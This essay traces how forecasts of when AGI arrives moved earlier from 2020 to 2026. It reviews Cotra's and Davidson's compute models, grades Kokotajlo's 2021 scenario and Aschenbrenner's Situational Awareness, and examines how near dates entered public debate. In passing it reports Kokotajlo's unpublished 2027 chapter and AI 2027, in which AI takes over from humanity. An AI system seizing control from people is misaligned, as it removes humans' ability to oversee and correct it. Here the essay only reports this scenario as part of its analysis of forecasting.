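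Cotra's model assumes that algorithms and chips improve at a set pace. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI takes over a growing share of research, so algorithms and chips improve faster, and the next AI system can take over more. Investors also spend more on AI as they see what it can do. Davidson assumed that each doubling of research effort produces about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of algorithms. Because that number is greater than one, progress can keep accelerating once AI supplies most of the effort.

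The model also depends on how much AI must improve between being useful and being able to do everything. Davidson's central guess was that an AI able to perform every task in the economy would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to perform 20% of them. If effective compute multiplied by 2.5 each year, that increase would take about ten years. In Davidson's model it takes less time, because AI does more of the research at each stage.

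According to Alexander, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. (Cotra's report put the original median at 2052.) Davidson had corrected a real omission, but that omission does not explain why Cotra's date now looks late. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that even 2043 felt late, although AI had barely begun to speed up its own improvement.

### Which inputs held

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with newer data, mostly from Epoch AI, and Alexander used the results to reassess Cotra's model.

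Cotra's forecast of physical computing power was very accurate. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that prices would halve every two and a half years. On those assumptions, a $1 billion budget would pay for a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra's spending forecasts had seemed high. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compared them with forecasts superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and their later forecasts implied that spending would double only about every eight years. Cotra had forecast a $1 billion run by 2025, but in 2022 she became less confident of it. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* judged her figure a bit too high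 and the superforecasters' much too low. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million to train, which is 40% of Cotra's forecast for 2025 and about eleven times the superforecasters' median for 2024.

The large error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra's rate amounts to an improvement of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates about 200%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes models becoming three times cheaper to develop each year because of better training techniques and data.

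Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every sixteen months. Cotra slowed this rate to one halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this one, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also depend on solving several separate problems. Her reasons were sensible, but progress turned out to be faster than the AlexNet rate. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for simple image recognition, while the most advanced AI still had a lot of room to improve.

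In the simplified calculation, if Cotra had kept the study's sixteen-month halving time, effective compute would have grown about 3.1-fold a year and the date would have been 2043 instead of 2049. If she had assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year, it would have been 2035. Her adjustment accounts for about six of the fourteen years' difference, and the study's original estimate accounts for the other eight.

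Alexander puts less emphasis on the slowdown that Cotra expected after 2025. Cotra forecast that physical compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2025, which matches what Epoch AI measured, and less than twofold a year after that. Alexander's figure of 10.7 assumes that it keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. In the simplified calculation, that change alone brings the date forward from 2049 to 2037, nearly as much as correcting the algorithms does. It is too early to call the predicted slowdown wrong. Companies cannot multiply their budgets forever, and Crox expected financial limits to slow the growth by about 2030.

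Davidson's estimate of the requirement may have been wrong too. His interactive model originally gave a date of around 2040 for full automation of the economy, and updating only the growth rates moves that to late 2034. But Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. From that, he derived a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶. Changing only the requirement gives 2032, and changing both gives 2028, or about 2030 once Crox allows for slower growth and a range of scenarios. The 2.5% is hard to verify, and Crox considered values from 1% to 10%, so the error in the requirement is much less certain than the error in the growth rates.

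There is already some evidence about the lifetime anchor, which requires the least computing power. With algorithms improving threefold each year, five years of progress make each operation worth about 240 of those in 2020, so the Grok 4 training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and the economy has not been transformed, so Cotra seems to have been right to give that anchor little weight. The short-horizon median is about 100 times larger than the Grok 4 equivalent, a gap that would take about two years to close at Alexander's rate.

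One reader of Alexander's essay suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's date more than any single input had, and that she would have adjusted something else if a better figure for algorithms had made the date sound too early. Alexander doubted this, because Cotra had relied on almost the only study available and most of her other inputs were accurate. The suspicion is hard to test, but Cotra did have some freedom within the model, since the changes she listed in 2022 brought her median forward by ten years without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress.

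### A cautious error

Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible unless the current approach to AI fails. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from compute-based models are now in the 2030s. Not all experts agree, as the spring 2026 survey shows. It is too early to judge whether Cotra's date is right, but her forecast of how fast algorithms would improve has already proved far too low.

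Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs and better use of each operation, at a time when many people doubted it. Her mistake was to assume that part of this trend would be slower than the best available measurement indicated. A slower rate needs as much evidence as a faster one, and considering only lower values biases the forecast. After the founders' failed promises, a slower rate looks like the responsible choice because a forecaster who expects too little seems less foolish than one who expects too much.

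Cotra spread her uncertainty about the computing power required over more than twenty orders of magnitude, but used single best guesses for future prices and budgets. She acknowledged that she had done "very little research" on the pace of algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also noted in 2022 that she had spent little time on the growth rates. Most of the debate was about whether anything about AI could be learned from brains and worms, and the growth rates got much less attention.

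## 2021 to 2024: the forecasts that looked startlingly accurate

Cotra's model spread its probabilities over decades, so readers could check little of it within a few years. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, turned her trends into a story that readers could check sooner. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes the state of AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. It was published more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

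Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, then wrote the most plausible 2023 he could think of, and continued year by year. He assumed that the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms would both improve about 50% faster than Cotra forecast, and that companies would spend slightly less than she expected. By 2025 in his story, better algorithms have cut the compute needed to train a large model tenfold since 2020. Cotra's rate gives about fourfold, and Epoch AI's later estimate gives about 240-fold, so his correction to her forecast was in the right direction but far too small.

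Daniel Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up many of the details in *What 2026 looks like*, and he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from the story. On another forum he titled it *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, but a story with dozens of details has no median in the usual sense.

### The essay and the events

Jonny Spicer graded the chapters for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Collier (2026) went through all five chapters with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The verdicts below draw on both reviews but follow the essay's own wording where a reviewer's paraphrase differs.

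| Chapter | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Models trained on images as well as text make GPT-3 obsolete, and companies turn them into chatbots | ChatGPT appeared in November, but Kokotajlo had expected the public models of that December to be somewhat better | Mostly right, slightly early |
| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | Estimates run from about $60 million to somewhat over $100 million | Too high |
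| 2023 | Revenue can repay training costs within a year or so | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 | Right |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars are not coming soon | Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco | Partly right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ | Right |
| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Chatbots kept growing quickly | Wrong |
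| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Right, but the date was too late |
| 2024 | AI propaganda and censorship spread widely | They spread much less than he expected, as far as anyone can tell | Mostly wrong |
| 2024 | Kamala Harris wins the presidency (implied in passing) | Harris became the Democratic candidate and lost | Wrong |
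| 2025 | Developers make models run longer and work in groups, instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models and agents drove much of the year's progress | Right |
| 2025 | AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, and the same methods lead to assistants | Cicero played well in 2022, and assistants came from training on mathematics, coding and web research | Wrong about the date and the route |
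| 2026 | AI assistants work for serious economic tasks | They do | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | More than a billion people use AI | Too low |
| 2026 | The internet splits into political territories, each with its own AI and software | Some platforms lean left or right, but nothing like this happened | Wrong |

Spicer split the first three chapters into 35 claims and judged 19 entirely right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. (The published totals for the last two groups are eight and six, but the yearly figures add up to nine and seven.) Spicer rated seven of the nine claims for 2022 entirely right, five of the ten for 2023, and seven of the 16 for 2024. Claims about technology were more accurate than claims about society, and Spicer thought the story underestimated what AI would be able to do.

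Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. The review was also not wholly independent, because Spicer changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who published AI 2027 with Kokotajlo a few weeks later.

The two reviews contradict each other on at least one claim. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train anything "substantially bigger" in 2024. Spicer counts this among the essay's three most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. Spicer was equally impressed by the prediction of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but at first supported it with a model that had used about a fourteenth as much compute. A reader then suggested Grok-2, which is much closer to the predicted figure.

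Many of the claims are too vague to score. In the story, hype builds in 2022, becomes "insane" in 2023, begins to fade in 2024 and grows again in 2026, but Kokotajlo did not say how to measure it. Most of the story's new AI apps in 2023 "don't actually work yet", though some do, which is true of new apps in most years. The story also has almost half of the people who worry about AI risk expecting a point of no return by 2030, but neither review cites a survey that could settle whether they did. Kokotajlo also expected chatbots to stop flatly denying that they have feelings, because users would find the denials boring. He calls this partly right, since companies have tried several approaches.

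Kokotajlo's largest miss was about politics. He expected campaigns to train models on whether a message had changed people's opinions, and technology companies to nudge users towards approved views. He also expected that by 2026 a conservative religious coalition would have built its own email, payment system and news service to escape those companies. He told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and willing to use moderation to influence debate. He had assumed that this trend would continue, much as he had extrapolated the growth of computing. Instead, companies became less willing to use moderation this way, and some of their leaders backed Donald Trump.

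In the same interview, he said he had basically missed on propaganda, but that the effect might still be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realising it. If nobody can tell whether this is true, the claim is one of the vague ones.

### What other people expected

None of this would be remarkable if everyone in 2021 had expected the same things. The best evidence of what people expected comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, started in the same month as Kokotajlo's essay. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes of $5,000 per question. They gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

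Two of the tests measured language models. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which a small group of computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, some at postgraduate level. Steinhardt reported the first year's results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) and the second year's in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

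| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 | Best score in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | about 68% | 86.4% |

Both 2022 results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters also expected slightly too little progress in recognising actions in videos, and slightly too much on the fourth test, which measures whether an image classifier still works on pictures altered to fool it.

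Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. In 2021 he was surprised that they predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and he was not sure that his own range would have included 50%. AI reached 50% in 2022, three years early. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Lifland's personal forecast for 2022 was further off than the contest's. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could draw, which may explain some of the error on MMLU, but Samotsvety's software had no such limit.

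The miss on MATH looks so large partly because Google happened to announce its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, just before the deadline. If Google had waited a few days, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters' prediction would have been too high. Their forecasts for later years would still have been too low.

The forecasters also had reasons to allow for a jump in scores. One of Steinhardt's readers pointed out that scores on an earlier language test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach top scores on leading tests within two years of the tests' release. A forecaster who knew about such cases could have assigned more probability to high scores without special insight into mathematics.

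Steinhardt learned quickly from the first round. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, close to the middle of what he expected. He also reviewed his reasoning, which few forecasters do, and found that he had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score but had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. The Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing advances would give 74.2%.

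In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, who made forecasts, argued with one another and revised their answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
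|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the specialists, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Both groups were too optimistic about progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the specialists' was 60 times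 too high.

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar error. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence post by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it did so in 2021. In mid-2022, researchers still thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could do a few months later.

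Kokotajlo did not forecast any of these test scores, so the best available comparison between his essay and the contests is the cost of training. He expected it to reach hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, about two years before GPT-4.5 reached that level. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the tournament specialists' median forecast for 2024 as $60 million. That equals Epoch AI's estimate for 2023, so in the short run the specialists were closer than Kokotajlo. But he foresaw the steep rise in spending that the tournament's forecasters missed. The specialists expected growth of less than 20% a year, and the superforecasters, who started from a lower figure, expected 11% at most.

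### How luck can look like foresight

Suppose that 200 people each make ten independent claims about the future, and that each claim has a 30% chance of coming true. Any one person has a 1.06% chance, or about one in 94, of getting seven or more right. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is 1 − 0.9894²⁰⁰, or about 88%, even though none of them knows anything that the others don't.

On average, about two of the 200 will do this well. If reviewers wait for the results before deciding whose forecasts to grade, they will probably choose those two. With only 20 people, the chance that anyone scores this high falls to 19%. Kokotajlo wrote his essay for a workshop on stories of this kind, and his is the one people still grade.

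Real forecasts are also not independent, which makes high scores much more common. Suppose all ten claims depend on whether larger language models keep getting better, and there is a one in three chance that they do. If they do, each claim has an 80% chance of coming true, and if they don't, 5%. Each claim still has a 30% chance overall, but one person's chance of getting seven or more right rises from 1% to 29%. Chatbots with paying users, investment in startups, large revenues, demand for chips and useful assistants all become likely once language models improve enough. Someone who correctly predicts all five has made one very good call and several reasonable deductions from it, which is less impressive than five separate discoveries.

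Graders who know the outcome can also unintentionally make a forecast look more accurate than it was. Collier restated Kokotajlo's "hundreds of millions of dollars" as "$100 million-plus" and counted it as correct. Kokotajlo also used the word "bureaucracies" for arrangements in which several copies of a model, or several calls to it, prompt and check one another. A reader in 2026 can fairly recognise these as the frameworks that run AI agents. But in the essay's chapter for 2024, models that write notes to themselves still get distracted and produce gibberish. In September of that year OpenAI released o1, which did much better on hard problems by reasoning at length in this way. A grader could therefore count the passage as right about the idea or wrong about the date.

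People forget most failed forecasts, especially those made by little-known people. *2025 in AI predictions* collects some of them. One person predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score listed is 37.2%. Another expected that within six months a small, continuously learning model would match GPT-4. Kokotajlo recalls that Amodei and a few other people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. He adds that far more people had dismissed AGI as science fiction, and that people tend to forget that mistake too.

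A good reputation can have the same effect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's essay, "He got it all right", which is much easier to remember than the exceptions that followed, including Diplomacy and the missing wave of propaganda.

### Why luck is not the whole explanation

Kokotajlo published the essay under his own name, with a year attached to each chapter, and anyone can still check the text. He wrote each year as a consequence of the one before, so he could not later drop the chip factories or the propaganda without leaving gaps in the story, whereas someone who publishes a hundred unconnected predictions can later point to the best ten.

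He probably had fewer real rivals than the 200 imaginary forecasters, because although thousands of people had opinions about AI in 2021, few had written a detailed history of the next five years. He expected critics to complain that the world had diverged from his story, and challenged them to produce one of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

Kokotajlo's best prediction was that by 2025 size would matter less and developers would concentrate on letting models work for longer before they answer. He could not have predicted this change just by extending the trend towards larger models. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be once a given technology existed. A model that predicts text well can be trained to hold a conversation, then to write its way towards better answers, and then to work with other copies of itself. He got the order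 and the dates roughly right, though he said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

How strongly a high score suggests skill depends on how common skill is. Suppose that ten of the 200 people in the earlier calculation are skilled, and that each of their claims has a 70% chance of coming true instead of 30%. On average, 6.5 of these ten will get seven or more right, along with two of the other 190. About three-quarters of the high scorers are then skilled, even though luck alone would probably have produced at least one high scorer. If only two of the 200 are skilled, the share is 38%. Nobody knows how common skill at forecasting AI is, but the essay also gave a mechanism that readers could examine in advance, which makes luck a less likely explanation than it would be if we had only the score.

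### From 2026 to 2027

The published story stops at the end of 2026, but Kokotajlo's plans for the next chapter also matter for how much to trust him. In a note he later added to *What 2026 looks like*, he said his median when he wrote it was about 2029. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over from humanity, and a singularity follows by 2029 at the latest. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, and put the earlier chapters online first. Nobody has graded this most extraordinary part of his forecast, because he never published it and its date has not arrived.

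He also thought that many readers who expected transformative AI to be more than twenty years away had found the story roughly right. If so, people with very different views of the 2030s could agree about 2022 to 2026, and the story's accuracy is evidence for all of those views. An example with invented numbers shows this. It lists three views of the future and the probability a reader might have assigned to each in 2021. In the example, events as close to the story as the real ones were 60% likely if language models kept improving and 5% likely if they did not.

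| View | Probability in 2021 | Chance of events like those in the story | Probability after the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving, and AI soon takes over | 10% | 60% | 28% |
| Models keep improving, but AI stays under control or changes the world slowly | 20% | 60% | 56% |
| Models stop improving before 2026 | 70% | 5% | 16% |

The reader should now think an early takeover nearly three times as likely as before, and it would be a mistake to ignore the essay's success. But the second view is still twice as likely as the first, as it was in 2021, because both made the same predictions for those five years. Events have mostly ruled out the third view. Choosing between the first two requires evidence about what happens when AI does most AI research, or about how well people can control AI.

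Kokotajlo disagrees in part, arguing that readers who accepted the story had not thought through what it implied. He asked them to name any ability needed for speeding up AI research, or for a takeover, that the AI systems he imagined for 2026 did not already have in some weak but growing form. If he is right, the second view was never as compatible with the story as its supporters believed. His argument is serious, but it has to be judged on its merits, because his record on chatbots and revenue does not show how quickly a weak ability becomes a decisive one.

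The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people in the tournament did on the resolved questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This result doesn't support the idea that people who are right about the next few years will also be right about the end of the century, but it is a weak test of Kokotajlo's case because most of the 38 questions were not about language models.

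When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should change people's minds, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that AI 2027 looked less far ahead in years than the 2021 essay, but further ahead in technology. The essay covered the path from models that predict text to models that act as agents. AI 2027 adds very large groups of agents, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion, and the forecast could be wrong about any of them. In 2025, the first year the scenario covers, measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

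## 2022 to 2025: how near dates became a premise of public debate

Until 2022, arguments about when AGI would arrive took place mostly among researchers, forecasters and the readers of a few websites. In May 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, told a newspaper columnist that he had read a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Forecasters' predicted dates had moved much nearer in the meantime, but most of that shift came about two years before publicity peaked.

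### The fall in the forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a long-running question about when someone will announce a general AI system. The system must meet four conditions, one of which involves robotics. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by an organisation that gives career advice, the expected wait fell from fifty years to five in about four years. The table adds dates from The Decoder and from the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

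| When Metaculus users answered | Median date for AGI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | About 35 years |
| 2023 | October 2031 | About 8 years |
| January 2025 | July 2031 | 6½ years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | Nearly 8 years |

The Metaculus forecast date for AGI moved about 26 years closer in a single year, then only a net three months closer by January 2025. When opinion pages began discussing AGI early that year, the date was almost the same as it had been in 2023.

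When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the forecast date for AGI on Metaculus was already moving earlier. One reader who commented on the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* wrote that the date had drifted later throughout 2021, then started falling sharply in about December. The reader could not explain the timing, because the models most likely to have changed people's minds appeared from February 2022 onwards. A calculation in the same discussion showed the date approaching by 16 years per year, which would put AGI on 31 October 2023. Extrapolating opinion in this way makes little sense, because forecasters who know that they will expect an earlier date next year have reason to expect it now. A steady trend in a forecast suggests that people are reacting too slowly, but it does not show when the event will happen.

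AI researchers shortened their forecasts at about the same time. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047, the largest shift between any two rounds. They also moved their estimate for when AI would write simple Python code from about 2027 to 2025, although 80,000 Hours thinks AI could arguably do it already.

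### Straight lines on a graph

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicts AGI by 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He used "AGI" to mean a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, forecasts progress by counting orders of magnitude.

Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold, and that better algorithms added another half. Together they increased effective compute tenfold a year, close to the factor of 10.7 that Scott Alexander later used when he reassessed Cotra's model. GPT-4 (2023) had used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2 (2019). Better algorithms added one or two orders of magnitude, bringing the total increase to between 4.5 and 6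 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five, a 100,000-fold increase.

Four years at his trend rates would give only four orders of magnitude, a 10,000-fold increase. To get five, he had to either count nearly five years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2027, or assume a computing cluster costing more than $100 billion. He thought such a cluster was plausible but was more confident of one costing tens of billions.

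Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from what he called "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps from models. Early language models did badly on hard mathematics problems because they had to answer immediately, as a person would if they had to give the first answer that came to mind. Letting the models work step by step could help as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. He thought the models of 2024 could sustain a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of connected reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and that millions of tokens would be equivalent to months.

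A researcher had found that in the board game Hex, using about 16 times as much computing during play could replace a tenfold increase in training. If language models behaved similarly, using ten thousand times as much computing when answering would be worth about a thousand times as much training, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Three months after the essay appeared, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1.

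The step from compute to ability is weaker. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size would probably produce models that outperform people with doctorates. Compute can be measured, but these school levels describe what impressed people at the time, and he admitted the comparison was highly imperfect. He had no measurement showing that equal multiples of compute produce equal steps up the human scale, or that a system near the top could run a research project. I. J. Good had made a similar leap in 1962, from a lizard to a baby to Newton.

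Aschenbrenner also warned that companies were running out of text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while one of the largest collections of web pages held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. He saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall, though he expected companies to find a way around the shortage. Near the end he wrote that "the error bars are large", but he gave no probabilities. He also made two different forecasts, either of which someone could fairly quote. He opened the chapter by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and later wrote, "We are on course for AGI by 2027."

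### The essay after two years

Many of the essay's predictions are specific enough to check. The table's revenue and investment figures come from a second podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026).

| Prediction | What happened by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models soon match experts, who score about 80%, on a test of doctoral-level science | They passed 80% before the end of 2024 | Right |
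| Chatbots develop into agents that complete long tasks | Programmers began delegating whole projects to them in late 2025 | Right |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Individual models fell on both sides of the trend, but close to it | Roughly right |
| Spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget by 2027 | Perhaps $600 billion in 2026 | Close |
| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Anthropic was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year in May | Probably too high |
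| Open models fade as companies keep their methods secret | The best stayed three to six months behind the leading closed models | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027 | One year is left | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | It had not done so by mid-2026 | Open |

Aschenbrenner was most accurate about investment and the next steps in the technology. The two predictions that made the essay famous, an automated AI researcher and the superintelligence that follows it, are for dates that have not yet arrived. His error about open models also weakens his advice. He wanted the government to guard the companies' secrets because he thought they would give America a lasting lead. A lead of a few months matters much less, unless those months fall during an intelligence explosion.

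People who recount a forecaster's record tend to leave out the mistakes. A New Yorker profile quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists four of Aschenbrenner's predictions, about infrastructure spending, Chinese spies, struggling software firms and AI that outperforms people with doctorates, and reports that all four have come true. The list omits his predictions about open models and revenue. Counting the infrastructure prediction as true is also generous, since $600 billion is about two-thirds of a defence budget of roughly $900 billion.

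Aschenbrenner has not postponed his date. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* describes a November 2026 letter to investors in which he predicted that Anthropic's model Claude would do 95% of the company's research work by November 2027. He also predicted "a civilization of alien geniuses" for 2028, "barring a regulatory ban".

### From Silicon Valley to the opinion pages

The essay spread quickly among people who already followed AI. Within weeks, Axios summarised it in ten takeaways in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Axios called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley and warned that none of it was "set in stone".

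Near dates for AGI drew much wider attention after OpenAI announced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Wiblin recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was probably three to five years away, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought "a country of geniuses" in a data centre was quite likely within two or three years.

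In March, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming." Ten days later, fellow columnist Kevin Roose published "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." Roose's forecast was narrower than that headline. He expected one or more companies to claim they had built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027.

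Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on 3 April. It received extensive coverage, including a popular video by 80,000 Hours, where Wiblin works. In May, Kokotajlo appeared on the podcast of another *Times* columnist, Ross Douthat. When Douthat interviewed Vance a few days later, the vice president said that he had read the scenario. But Vance also said that innovation had more often made workers more productive than replaced them, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario's events and suggests that he had not adopted its forecast.

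### How the qualifications disappeared

Part of the forecasts' authority came from the people making them. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, by his account for showing a safety document to outside experts. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, describes his essay as sharing an insider's understanding of where AI is heading. Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI. Company leaders and their staff see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But they also need to raise money, and outsiders cannot inspect the unreleased systems. Barkett argues that this secrecy gives a few companies unusual power to define what the technology means.

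Insiders may also be repeating one another. *AI 2027* begins by citing dates predicted by three chief executives. According to Varun, Aschenbrenner is married to Amodei's chief of staff and shares office space with Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI leaders for hours at a time on his podcast. A columnist who hears "two or three years" from several such people has less independent evidence than it seems. The same was true for readers of Muehlhauser's collection, in which many entries came from one mailing list.

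A dated story is also easier to remember than a spread of probabilities. According to Wiblin, *AI 2027* depicts AI that could outperform the best programmers about a year and a half earlier than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected it. They added a note "to prevent misunderstandings" in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, when a great many people had already read or watched the story. They explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

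*AI 2027* also lists "previous forecasting successes" among its sources, referring to the track record of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Aschenbrenner similarly cited the failures of sceptics. He wrote that they had repeatedly said deep learning would never do something and had quickly been proved wrong, so "you should never bet against deep learning". His criticism of those sceptics is fair, but he did not count the optimists who had also been wrong.

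Omitting a few words made Altman's claim about AGI sound stronger. He wrote that OpenAI was "confident" it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Wiblin quotes the sentence without the final phrase, and a Forbes headline shortened it to "We Know How To Build AGI", omitting both that phrase and "confident". Critics exaggerated the claim too. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes much of the industry's agenda, cites the post to support its statement that AI companies constantly assert AGI is "months or weeks away", but the post gives no date for AGI.

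On 17 March 2025 CNBC reported that Hassabis expected AI to match people at any task in five to ten years. Two and a half weeks later, *AI 2027* cited an earlier interview and counted him among the executives who predicted AGI within five years, which left out the later half of his range. Amodei also gave a wider range than most people repeated. In a statement quoted in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he said his "country of geniuses" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

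### Forecasts that help themselves come true

A forecast is reflexive when it affects the events it forecasts. Moore's law is the classic example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chip makers came to plan around this pace because each expected its rivals to keep to it. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps listing what its many suppliers would have to deliver and when. Moore's prediction looked prescient because the industry had used it as a schedule and met it.

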